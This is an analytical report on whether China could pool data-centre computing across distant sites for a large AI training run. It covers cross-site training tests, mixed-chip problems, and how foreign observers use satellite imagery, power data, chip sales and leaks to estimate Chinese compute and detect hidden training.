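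Zhou and colleagues kept traffic between the sites low by using tensor parallelism only inside each server and data parallelism only inside each site, so that only pipeline traffic crossed the long link. Assuming Mixtral's standard width of 4,096 numbers per token, a step with 30 sequences sends about 4 gigabytes in each direction, while exchanging all 101 billion parameters would send about 200 gigabytes. The long link therefore needed to carry only about half a gigabit per second, which fits the sharp slowdown when the testers limited it to 0.4 gigabits per second.

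This is good evidence that engineers can split a small training job across 2,000 kilometres with little loss of speed if the network protects the job from other traffic. It is very weak evidence about frontier training because the test was so small. Its 24 H20s have a lower combined peak speed than four H100s. The run of 5×10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 186,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 50,000 times as many as the test used. At the best two-site speed, the 24 chips would need more than 30 years to process ten trillion tokens.

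Pipeline traffic also grows with the speed of the run, because every token the chips process has to cross the long link. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a run doing 64 EFLOPS of useful work on a trillion-parameter model would process about 11 million tokens per second. If the model used 16,000 two-byte numbers to represent each token, the link would have to carry about 2.7 Tbps continuously in each direction. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they process tokens faster and generate even more traffic.

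At that scale, splitting the pipeline between sites loses most of its advantage over exchanging the whole model. Data parallelism with infrequent exchanges would put much less load on the link, because sending 2 terabytes every 100 steps, at 16 seconds per step, averages only 10 Gbps. However, it could reduce model quality, a risk the Nanjing tests did not measure.

The white paper also makes more modest claims than Liu's article about who would use such a system. Zhou and colleagues expect developers of large general models to use no more than three dedicated sites, preferably in one city and with the same chips. Their own system is for companies that adapt existing models, typically with a few dozen chips for about three days. They therefore present long-distance pooling mainly as a way to use idle capacity, and their paper offers little support for the idea that pooling could replace a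 large frontier cluster.

### Other long-distance runs

China Telecom and Huawei have tested a much larger cluster over a shorter distance. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test using 1,024 GPUs in two data centres 120 kilometres apart. The team adjusted the traffic from each server, kept more communication inside each site, and gave the most urgent packets priority. Performance fell by 3 percent over the long link. The paper describes the system as the first production deployment of training across data centres.

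The 120-kilometre test, which used 1,024 GPUs, is the largest cross-site run in China for which these published accounts give a chip count. Even if all those GPUs were as fast as H100s, they would supply less than 1 percent of the computing that the 90-day run needs. Larger cross-site runs may well exist, since Chinese companies have announced many tests with few details. The three state carriers have tried distances from tens of kilometres to about a thousand. Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with China Telecom and China Unicom, announced training on mixed chips across 1,500 kilometres, but the white paper's account doesn't give the size of the model or the number of chips.

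Companies outside China have done this at larger scale. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre, although the distances are not public. A frontier model can therefore be trained at several sites, but the American developers had plenty of advanced chips and could plan their sites and links as one system. A state agency would have to combine machines that different owners bought for different purposes. Kryś and colleagues also warn that rules based on a run's total computing become harder to enforce when a developer divides the run among several providers.

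A Chinese customer could arrange something similar without a state platform. Fang Lei of DataCanvas told 杨 and 何 that a model developer could rent computing from his company and others and use the sites together over fast private lines. He thought the customer, who cares most about the cost, should coordinate this. Fang sells computing and describes no completed run of this kind, but his account fits how Zhou and colleagues expect large developers to behave.

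### Mixed chips

Mixing different chips in one run can slow training even when the links are fast. In a pipeline, each stage has to wait for the others, so the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole run. If one site's chips are half as fast as the other's and each site holds half the model, the faster chips are idle half the time. Engineers can give the slower chips fewer layers, but they also have to allow for differences in memory and in the speed of the connections between chips. Data parallelism has the same problem, because all copies of the model must finish a step before they can combine their results.

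Zhou and colleagues tested a mix of chips by adding four BI150 cards, from the Chinese maker Iluvatar CoreX, to the 24 H20s. The time per step fell to 54.5 seconds, from 60.7 on the H20s alone at one site. Token throughput per card was 95 percent of that in the H20-only run. Chips from two makers can therefore share a job, but the BI150s made up only a seventh of the cards. Fitting four extra cards into an existing pipeline is much easier than balancing tens of thousands of Nvidia and Huawei chips of several generations.

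### Software and separate owners

Chips from different makers need different software for calculation and communication. A program that runs well on each of two types of chip may still fail when they work together, because their communication libraries may not be compatible. *大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists an incomplete and dependent software stack among five main challenges for China's AI computing, separately from hardware limits.

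Joint runs are harder when the data centres have separate owners, because each centre has its own job queue and priority rules. A run that needs chips at two centres can start only when enough are free at both. If two such runs each hold half the chips they need, neither can proceed. In one trial, the testers deliberately occupied chips in Qingyang after the scheduler had offered them for a joint run, and the launch failed. The run started only after the system evicted another job. Data centres that were planned separately may also use the same internal network addresses, so engineers need an extra layer of software to keep their traffic apart.

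Zhou and colleagues conclude that barriers between data centre owners, including control over data, divided authority over scheduling and a lack of trust, are becoming more of a constraint than the differences between chips. A state project that used only one carrier's sites would avoid many of these barriers.

### Cluster size

The number of sites needed also limits pooling. Strider and SCSP found an average of 3.7 EFLOPS per centre, so supplying the 184 EFLOPS needed for the 90-day run would take about 50 centres. All of them would have to stay available for three months, and a fault at any one could interrupt the rest unless the software could continue without it. The Chinese tests with published details joined only two sites at a time.

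Chinese industry is meanwhile connecting more chips within each site. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026) describes a Huawei machine that links 1,024 processors so closely that they work like one computer. Huawei showed it at a Shanghai exhibition where nearly every computing company had a similar product.

Some single sites are now very large. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* reports that in August 2026 the NDRC announced that the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips had entered service at the National Supercomputing Internet's core node in Zhengzhou. In the same article, Liu Zhijun of China Telecom says that a new cluster of about 10,000 domestic chips in the Greater Bay Area hub could cut the training time for a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months, which is a builder's forecast for a single site. Peng Cheng Laboratory is also planning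 a direct optical link of about 1,000 kilometres between Shenzhen and Guizhou, using fibre with four channels in each strand, which could ease bandwidth limits between two large sites.

A few large sites close together are therefore better candidates for a joint run than dozens of small ones scattered across the hubs. By Epoch AI's estimates, VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's site in Hohhot together have about 204,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 90-day run needs. The two cities are about 120 kilometres apart, the same distance as in the China Telecom and Huawei test. But a joint run there would involve nearly 200 times as much computing as that test, probably with different chips at each site, and two private companies would have to cooperate.

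## What foreign observers can see of Chinese data centres

Epoch AI estimated the size of the campuses in Ulanqab and Hohhot from satellite pictures, company statements and estimates of chip sales. Other outside observers use electricity figures, tenders and local news, and governments can also use informants and intercepted communications. This evidence is good for establishing that a data centre exists but weaker for estimating how much computing it holds, and it seldom shows what the chips are working on.

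### Satellite and infrared images

Optical satellites photograph sites from above by recording reflected sunlight. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of plain, box-shaped backup generators along its sides, and a substation that brings in power. In China a building often covers the substation, but the cables are still visible. Cooling is the most useful feature for estimating size, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that has to leave the building.

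The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how far satellite images of data centres can be trusted. Analysts can recognise the main features when each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, but they need finer detail to count the small fans on some chillers. Images cost from about 15 dollars to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, monthly images of a ten-square-kilometre campus would cost about 1,800 dollars a year.

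The study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary city buildings without the usual signs of a data centre. By Epoch AI's estimate of power use at Chinese sites, 50 megawatts of computing equipment would support roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents. Some large sites are also hard to measure. According to Epoch, Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

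Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts could not easily use them to determine the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see chips indoors, but argues that analysts can use the images to check construction claims and broadly estimate capacity. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, found that official timelines did not always match what was on the ground.

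The number of Chinese sites in the federation's work is uncertain. The news site gentic.news credits the federation with finding 37 new AI data centres in 12 countries, including six in China and 18 in the United States. But the federation's study is built on two cases outside China, and its Chinese material includes a picture of Alibaba's campus in the Zhangjiakou cluster. A worldwide count does not fit that study, so the figure of six needs a better source.

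Thermal images can show whether a site is running. Epoch sometimes uses ones taken by drones, but foreign researchers would struggle to fly drones over Inner Mongolia. Free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels 100 metres across, so a whole data hall can fit inside one. The satellites also record surface temperatures, while much of a data centre's heat leaves as warm air or water vapour. Their images are therefore better for showing that a large site is on than for measuring its power.

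### From cooling towers to chips at Horinger

The best-documented measurement of a Chinese AI site is of Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area, near Hohhot. Cottier and Bye (2026) describe the method in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, so an estimate based on floor area would treat them all alike. But in the North zone, one building had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so they need much more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded the North zone and kept four buildings in the other two zones.

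| Step | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power that the cooling could support in four buildings | 286 megawatts | Satellite pictures and a model of cooling equipment |
| Power after allowing for empty racks | about 216 megawatts | Reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent |
| Power in the three buildings already running | 170 megawatts | Moving fans, vapour, parked cars |
| Chips in those three buildings | about 113,000 | Estimates of Huawei's chip sales |
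| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's published chip speeds |

To get the first figure, Epoch multiplied the number of cooling units by the heat each can remove. It estimated each unit's capacity from visible features, such as the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of commercial products. It then divided the total by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, the same model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling for seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit for that site implied almost exactly the same figure.

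The cooling could support 286 megawatts if every rack were full. Epoch AI's directory entry for the campus multiplies that capacity by the rack occupancy reported for the whole Horinger New Area, which lowers the satellite estimate by about a quarter. The occupancy rate is a Chinese statistic, and outside observers cannot check whether Huawei's halls match the district average.

Epoch looked for moving cooling fans to tell which buildings were running. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan appears with coloured ghost images. Epoch found these on the first building in June 2025, 20 months after land clearing began, and later on two more. One picture also showed what looked like vapour above the cooling towers. Moving fans show that a building is cooling something, but not how hard its chips are working. For the fourth building, Epoch relied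 on a local-government notice of a completion filing around 23 September 2026 and allowed three more months for installing servers.

The pictures do not show which chips the buildings contain. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. On that assumption, the first building has a mix of the older Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, and the others have only the 910C. They rate a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100. Heim and Pilz were right on this point, since the estimate depends on sales data that satellites cannot supply.

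Epoch gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, an almost fourfold range. Part of this uncertainty comes from the cooling model. Product specifications suggest that the model could be off by a factor of two, although Epoch's analysis suggests that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, using the wrong model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which Epoch recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size.

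Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks on the estimates for Horinger: a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. If the substation must also supply the cooling, its size fits the estimate of 216 megawatts better than the full 286, because Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads would raise 216 megawatts to about 302 and 286 to 400. Xataka does not explain whether Epoch had already subtracted the overheads, so this agreement may be a coincidence.

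Even the upper end of the interval, 141,000 H100-equivalents, is below the 186,000 needed to complete a 5×10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. At the central estimate, the same run would take Huawei about seven months using the whole campus.

Cottier and Bye concluded that Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. They searched China's main hubs broadly, examined several leading candidates more closely, and judged that only VNET's Ulanqab campus and Huawei's site in Wuhu were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. They attribute the weakness of Huawei's chips to American export controls and consider energy abundant. Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 chips are each about three times as fast as Huawei's 910C.

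This is strong evidence about the size of China's known sites, but a search that starts from known hubs could miss a site elsewhere.

### Sugon 8000 and the heat of 100,000 chips

Sugon 8000, a computing system in Zhengzhou, reportedly has 100,000 chips in a hall of 2,000 square metres. It is presumably the 100,000-chip cluster that the NDRC announced in August 2026. Huawei uses three large buildings for a similar number of chips, so an observer who judged data centres by floor area could easily overlook Sugon 8000. The reported area probably leaves out cooling and electrical equipment, since the computing racks alone would fill much of the hall.

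The chips draw just as much power in a small hall. By a common estimate, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and Nvidia's rating of up to 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server gives almost the same total. Sugon's chips may draw more or less than H100s, but Epoch's estimates for Horinger work out at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and networking. For Zhengzhou, 100 to 150 megawatts is a reasonable range. Over a year, 130 megawatts comes to 1.1 billion kilowatt-hours, about 11 times the figure Xinhua gave in 2022 for a single very large data centre.

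The Zhengzhou hall must remove 130 megawatts of heat from 2,000 square metres. That is 65 kilowatts per square metre, about 65 times the strength of full sunlight. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 and estimated that they could remove about 200 megawatts. At that rate, Zhengzhou would need nearly 80 chillers, which would probably take up more ground than the hall. If it used towers like those in Omaha, it would need about five. Much of the visible evidence of a dense hall is therefore outside the building.

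The cooling might not attract attention, however. Zhengzhou has more than 12 million people and plenty of industry, so an analyst would need a reason to look at one group of cooling towers among many. Cottier and Bye also did not include Zhengzhou among the sites they thought likely to match Horinger, possibly because the chips there are slower than Huawei's or because they did not review it closely.

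### Electricity supply

A data centre's power supply limits its size. Where a company builds its own generators, outsiders can also check its claims. Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab has wind farms with a capacity of 420 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. At the site's typical wind output of 35 to 40 percent of capacity, they would supply an average of 147 to 168 megawatts. That is 61 to 70 percent of the 240 megawatts expected for the first two phases, in line with the company's target of more than 60 percent. This calculation does not show whether the chips have arrived.

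Published power figures for the same campus can differ widely because they describe different things. Tom's Hardware reports that Envision built the first 120 megawatts of Galaxy in under a year and plans up to 800 megawatts for computing equipment by the end of 2027. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, based on an Al Jazeera investigation, reports that the first phase delivered nearly 200 megawatts and that the company plans more than 2,000 megawatts. Some of these figures may include cooling while others don't. Mistaking planned capacity for working capacity would cause a far larger error than the cooling model does.

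Regional electricity statistics cover too many kinds of customer to isolate AI, as the Ulanqab figures showed. Hourly readings from a single site would be more useful, because demand for chatbots rises and falls with the users' day, while a training run tends to keep its chips busy around the clock for weeks. Grid operators may have such readings, but foreign researchers normally do not.

### Chip production and imports

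Counting chips lets observers estimate the most computing power China could have, wherever the chips are. Cottier and Bye use Epoch's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. On that estimate, Horinger had received about 11 percent of all 910Cs by August. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch's total is about 195,000 higher, but it covers one more quarter, and 195,000 is roughly a quarter's shipments at the 2025 rate. This agreement makes the estimates more credible, although both firms may be using some of the same supply-chain information.

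The 910Cs alone would provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the capacity implied by China's official total for September 2026. The rest must come from Huawei's 910Bs and its other chips, from other Chinese makers and from foreign chips, including smuggled ones that don't appear in customs records. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packed next to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

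Chip counts therefore help observers judge whether a very large secret stock is plausible, but they do not show where the chips are or what they are running. If Epoch's sales figure is right, about 800,000 of the 910Cs sold by March are outside Horinger, and no public map shows where most of them are.

### Tenders, filings and local publicity

State buyers publish tenders that can name the site, budget and type of chip before construction is finished. Reuters used these tenders to add up state spending on data centres. But a tender records only a plan, and more than 100 projects were cancelled in 18 months. Private companies do not have to publish their purchases in the same way.

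Company filings cover only part of the market. Everlyn and colleagues report that GDS and VNET, the only two Chinese data-centre landlords listed in the United States, signed 1.3 gigawatts of large orders in the first half of 2026. But they took barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and 2026. ByteDance, the country's largest tenant, is private and rents nearly all its space. Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers, which a survey of sites in China would miss.

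Local publicity is often the first sign that a site exists. Officials hold ceremonies when construction starts, newspapers report investments, and journalists visit. AFP photographed Huawei's data centre in Gui'an in July 2026. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) calls it the company's largest and describes European-style buildings with a clock tower and an arched bridge. From above, it may look less like a data centre than many factories do, but Huawei has not hidden it. Local announcements are usually reliable about a site's location and owner, though officials have reasons to exaggerate its size.

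Companies sometimes announce what they have trained. Meituan, the food-delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. Companies announce only the training runs they want to publicise, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that there was no secret one.

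### Why public databases list so few Chinese sites

Globaia's *The Build-out* uses an Epoch dataset of 86 sites, only three of which are in China. It attributes the low number to limits on what researchers can verify from open sources. MIIT counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September. The Ulanqab and Horinger campuses, for which Epoch's capacity estimates are given above, together account for about 8 percent of the capacity China reports.

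Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its coverage at 44 percent of the world's AI computing in September 2026. By 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the missing share is due to how researchers find sites. Epoch starts from company announcements, news, existing databases and social media, then looks for satellite pictures and permits. American local governments often post permits online that list a site's backup generators, but comparable Chinese documents are harder to find. The database also focused strongly on the United States at first, and it leaves out most sites that opened before 2024.

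Architecture of Territory's *The Production of Cloud* (2026), a student atlas from ETH Zurich, records blurred satellite images of the Zhangjiakou cluster and street maps that don't line up with them. Chinese rules require published maps to use a coordinate system that shifts locations by up to several hundred metres, which probably explains the misalignment. Analysts can avoid both problems by buying new satellite images, but volunteers who rely on free maps may put a data centre in the wrong place.

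An analyst who knows a site's name still has to work out which halls belong to which company before counting the fans. The *Huawei* page on Horinger in Baxtel, a commercial directory, lists six numbered China Telecom facilities within about 2.6 kilometres of Huawei's campus, but the free listing gives no power figures for them. Everlyn and colleagues say that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 megawatts in under 12 months, so a database that relies on a few pictures a year will lag behind construction.

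SemiAnalysis's commercial database covers more than 1,000 Chinese data centres, so a short public list does not mean that the sites are secret. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* notes that clusters such as Horinger, Zhongwei and Qingyang are relatively remote, which should make new buildings there easier to spot than in a crowded city. Still, Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. The public therefore knows more about individual large sites than about the country's total capacity.

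### What China publishes and what it withholds

Chinese sources publish a lot about data centre locations and totals. Local officials benefit from the publicity because it attracts investors and shows Beijing that they are carrying out its plans. Beijing does not publish the site-by-site census behind the totals.

China stopped submitting its most advanced supercomputers to the TOP500, a list whose entries describe each machine's processors and identify its owner. The United States had already put several Chinese supercomputing centres under export restrictions, and China plausibly wanted to avoid more, though Beijing has not confirmed this. The entry of the all-Chinese LineShine in June 2026 suggests that owners submit a machine when the prestige seems worth more than the secrecy.

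Given these habits, an AI cluster's absence from the TOP500 is weak evidence that it does not exist. It would be more surprising for a 200-megawatt campus in a national hub to get no local publicity, because officials there usually have strong reasons to publicise such projects.

### Informants, leaks and intercepted communications

People with inside knowledge can reveal what a data centre's chips are used for, which satellite images cannot show. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia for inference, with no current plans to use them for training. Images of the finished building could help estimate its power, but would look much the same for either use. The report relies on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek could change its plans after the chips arrive.

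Leaks can also be unusually detailed. In the transcript that Tech Buzz China analyses, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's computing infrastructure and how it trains and deploys its models. But such documents surface by chance, and analysts need to check that they are genuine and complete.

Even a visit may not show who uses a site. Analysts from SemiAnalysis toured the Galaxy campus in September and saw the electrical system in a 5-megawatt hall. Tom's Hardware could not name the two internet companies the campus serves. A government's military or research projects would be even harder to identify on a tour arranged by the owner.

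What intelligence services know about Chinese data centres is not public. They can buy the same commercial satellite images as Epoch, so they can locate and measure known sites at least as well, and the larger services have their own satellites. Recruiting an employee or intercepting a company's communications could reveal what its chips are training. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk's analysts could only hope that the United States secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing power.

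## Whether pooling makes a large training run easier to hide

Foreign observers might detect a state's training run through a new building, a heavy power supply, a large purchase of chips, an unusual contract, an employee who talks, or the finished model. Pooling leaves most of these clues unchanged, because a run on existing machines needs no new building or chips whether or not the machines are pooled. Pooling does make a data centre's ownership a weaker guide to who is using it. Its effect on secrecy depends on how much observers rely on ownership, and on how many new clues a shared platform creates.

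### How pooling could help

A known data centre with ordinary customers could be busy serving them rather than running a large training job. Epoch AI defines the sites in its directory as places where companies may experiment on, train or deploy models, and says that the buildings at a site might not be networked together. A listing therefore doesn't show what the chips are doing, or whether two buildings at the same site are working on the same job.

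Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this kind of cover is a general problem with AI. They use a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which holds that arms control treaties work best when outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. They conclude that general-purpose AI meets both conditions poorly. A national pool would meet them even less well, because a court, a logistics company and a military laboratory could in principle all use the same machines.

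A cover story for a hidden training run works only if it is plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a large AI company that claims to have used a billion dollars' worth of computing for weather simulations, which would look suspicious. In China, inference would be a far more believable explanation, because the uncertainty about how much capacity chatbots use is several times larger than the share that the 90-day run of 5×10^26 FLOP would need, about 7 percent of the national total.

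The Chinese government also knows much more than outsiders about how much computing capacity is in use. Its trial platform monitors most of the country's AI capacity, but the public sees only totals. An official could use such a system to find spare capacity without publishing a tender. If a state carrier owned that capacity, a ministry might not need a commercial customer, so there might be no lease for a landlord to report to investors.

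In principle, pooling would do most to hide a training run if it let many small sites do the work of a large one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The average centre in the Strider and SCSP data would draw 7 or 8 megawatts at Epoch's ratio for Chinese sites, which is below that limit. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that spreading training over many small clusters would make it harder for inspectors to find undeclared ones.

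A site that satellites can miss may still be well known. Strider and SCSP listed capacity figures for 94 centres, many of which local governments or companies are eager to advertise. The run would also need about 50 average centres, and joint training across them is unproven.

### The debate over secret national projects

The best-known claim that China could build up AI computing in secret comes from Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2024, the host asked him what Xi Jinping should do if convinced that more computing would produce much better AI. Patel answered that Xi would have to pool the country's chips, perhaps under one company's control. He said that China was still getting more than a million Nvidia chips a year, but that no Chinese company was publicly known to have a system of 100,000, the scale at which American laboratories were training. The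 best Chinese models seemed to come from a company with 10,000 to 16,000.

Patel thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months because its power industry expands so quickly, and he didn't think outsiders would notice. A gigawatt is small next to the demand from Chinese factories, and he believed one aluminium mill used more than five gigawatts.

Patel imagined moving chips into one hidden site, whereas the national network leaves chips where they are and sends them work, so his argument is not about pooling. His main point was that electricity use would not give the site away. The Ulanqab figures support this, because they do not distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers. But electricity is only one clue, and a gigawatt site would also need a great deal of cooling equipment. Patel also said that China had made no such push to centralise. The NDRC announced the first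 cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips when it entered service in 2026.

The other guest, Jon Y of the YouTube channel Asianometry, replied that a very large project would attract attention and perhaps sabotage. He also worried that a poor manager at the top would become a single point of failure. Patel doubted that sabotage would be that easy, since operators can isolate training systems from outside networks, but he agreed that centralising might slow research by leaving fewer teams to try their own ideas. According to the contents list for a later episode with Patel, China gets less than 10 percent of new computing, though its laboratories need less. If so, a secret project would have to take scarce chips from companies that want them.

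Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. They consider a race to build artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, they argue, its rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A state could avoid that danger if its rivals did not understand the technology, if it could mislead them about its progress, or if they expected to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could mislead its rivals, who could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. They note that even the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, leaked to the Soviet Union.

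This argument applies only partly to a pooled Chinese run. Katzke and Futerman mainly discuss an American project that China is trying to detect, and foreigners can learn much more from public permits and company filings in the United States than in China. They also have in mind a huge construction effort, while a 90-day run on existing machines would need none. They concede in a footnote that distributed training, of which pooling is a form, or methods that need less computing could make control harder. The Manhattan Project example is also mixed evidence, since Soviet spies learned of the work years before the American public did.

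Katzke and Futerman are most persuasive about projects much larger than anything the Chinese pool could attempt. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate that an American national project could complete a run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, using about 7.4 gigawatts. They deliberately leave open how secret the project would be. Completing that run in 90 days at 35 percent of peak speed would take about 28 times the capacity that China reported in September 2026, so China could not do it in the near future, secretly or openly.

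### How pooling could expose a run

Most of China's AI capacity is in hubs that officials want people to know about. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) includes footage of construction in Ulanqab and interviews with local farmers. Few large sites in the hubs are therefore entirely unknown, though this openness doesn't show what the chips compute.

The network capacity that the state can schedule, about 7 percent of the national total at the end of 2025, is also too small for the 90-day run. The run would take half of MIIT's larger pool. Companies that lost their machines would complain, but Tencent and others were already complaining about shortages in 2026, so foreign observers might not see these complaints as a sign of anything new.

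Somebody would also have to bear the cost. Three months on 186,000 H100s would cost about 5.8 billion yuan, or roughly 850 million dollars, at September 2026 rents for H100 servers around Shanghai. If the state paid the owners, there would be payments and contracts. If it didn't, the owners would lose revenue, and their managers and perhaps their investors would ask about the loss.

Mixed hardware makes a pooled run still harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the gap in peak speed between the leading Chinese and Western chips narrowed from about tenfold in 2018 to about threefold. The chips in a pool that has bought both kinds over several years are therefore badly matched for a single job. A planner would probably want a few sites with matching chips, and wouldn't need a national platform to choose them.

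A shared platform also involves more people, so there would be more chances for word of a secret training run to get out. Under MIIT's design, a job can pass through a service centre, a reseller, a telecom carrier and the owner of the machines. If a run were spread across 50 data centres, staff at each would see chips working for the same customer for three months. They would see only part of the job, and many would have no idea what it was. Still, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts spies, whistleblowers and accidental leaks among the sources that can add confidence that no secret AI project is under way.

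Records that Chinese organisations create for domestic reasons sometimes reach foreigners. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, analysed government documents from Xinjiang and found references to American and Taiwanese technology in data-centre projects there. It also reports that China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary, which operates at least four data centres, serves bodies designated as military or intelligence agencies. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô summarised a *Bloomberg* report based on filings to a Chinese regulator in November 2026, which showed that a data centre in China had Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. American rules bar the export of these chips to China.

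These cases show that paperwork can reveal a site's hardware and some of its customers, even when the subject is sensitive, but neither reveals a training run. The Xinjiang documents and the regulator's filings come from ordinary administration, so this evidence does not depend on a shared platform.

### The network and the state's own powers

Much of the concern about pooling is really about the power of the Chinese state. Even without a scheduling platform, Beijing could order a state carrier to clear a data hall, limit what newspapers report, and keep a finished model to itself. If the state did not direct it, the network would be a marketplace much like a commercial cloud service, where outsiders already cannot see what customers are running.

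Berg and Ho estimate that putting American AI computing under one organisation would multiply the capacity of the largest project by four or five, even if total capacity grew no faster. A similar multiple is plausible for China, because SemiAnalysis found that the largest cloud company there leases a fifth of national data-centre capacity. The comparison is rough, since that share covers more than AI chips. The gain would come from the authority to reassign machines or install new chips in one place, not from a better way of matching jobs to idle servers.

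The state was using this kind of authority before its platforms could schedule much. According to Hanso, each hub set up a leading group to manage construction after the 2022 launch, with provincial officials heading those in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and the Yangtze River Delta. For a joint run, control over where data centres are built may matter more than control over scheduling, because linking several halls in one city is much easier than linking centres 2,000 kilometres apart. *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower*, OODA Loop's summary of a Financial Times report, says that 15 companies, including Huawei, have built data centres in Wuhu, at a total investment of 37 billion dollars.

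The network gives officials a better picture of which machines are free, which saves time. It also makes it normal for a data centre to run work for a distant customer it barely knows. This could help with secrecy, although commercial cloud companies had made remote customers normal long before the state became involved. The network therefore seems to add little to what the state can already do. It could add more if the platforms began to allocate capacity by command instead of for money, but none of their published rules provide for this.

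### The pool, a company's fleet and a closed site

A state that wanted to do a large training run could use the national pool, work with a single company that has many chips, or build a separate closed site. Each option would leave foreign observers with different gaps in their knowledge.

| Question | National pool | One company's large fleet | Separate closed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the site? | Usually known for large sites, and often for small ones through local publicity | Usually known for the company's own campuses, less often for rented halls | Sometimes known from satellite images |
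| How much computing does it have? | National totals, plus outside estimates for a few large sites | A rough estimate for campuses that analysts have measured | Unknown unless power and cooling equipment are visible |
| Is a large run under way? | Not visible from outside without a leak | Not visible from outside, but often known later if the company releases the model | Not visible from outside without a leak |
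| What is it for? | Hardest to know, because the platform can separate user from owner | Often clear from the company's products, though a state contract could stay unknown | Inferred from who controls the site |

Analysts know most about companies' computing fleets, such as Huawei's at Horinger, where Epoch AI tracks the construction of each building. They also often learn about a company's training runs after the fact, because companies publicize their models to attract customers.

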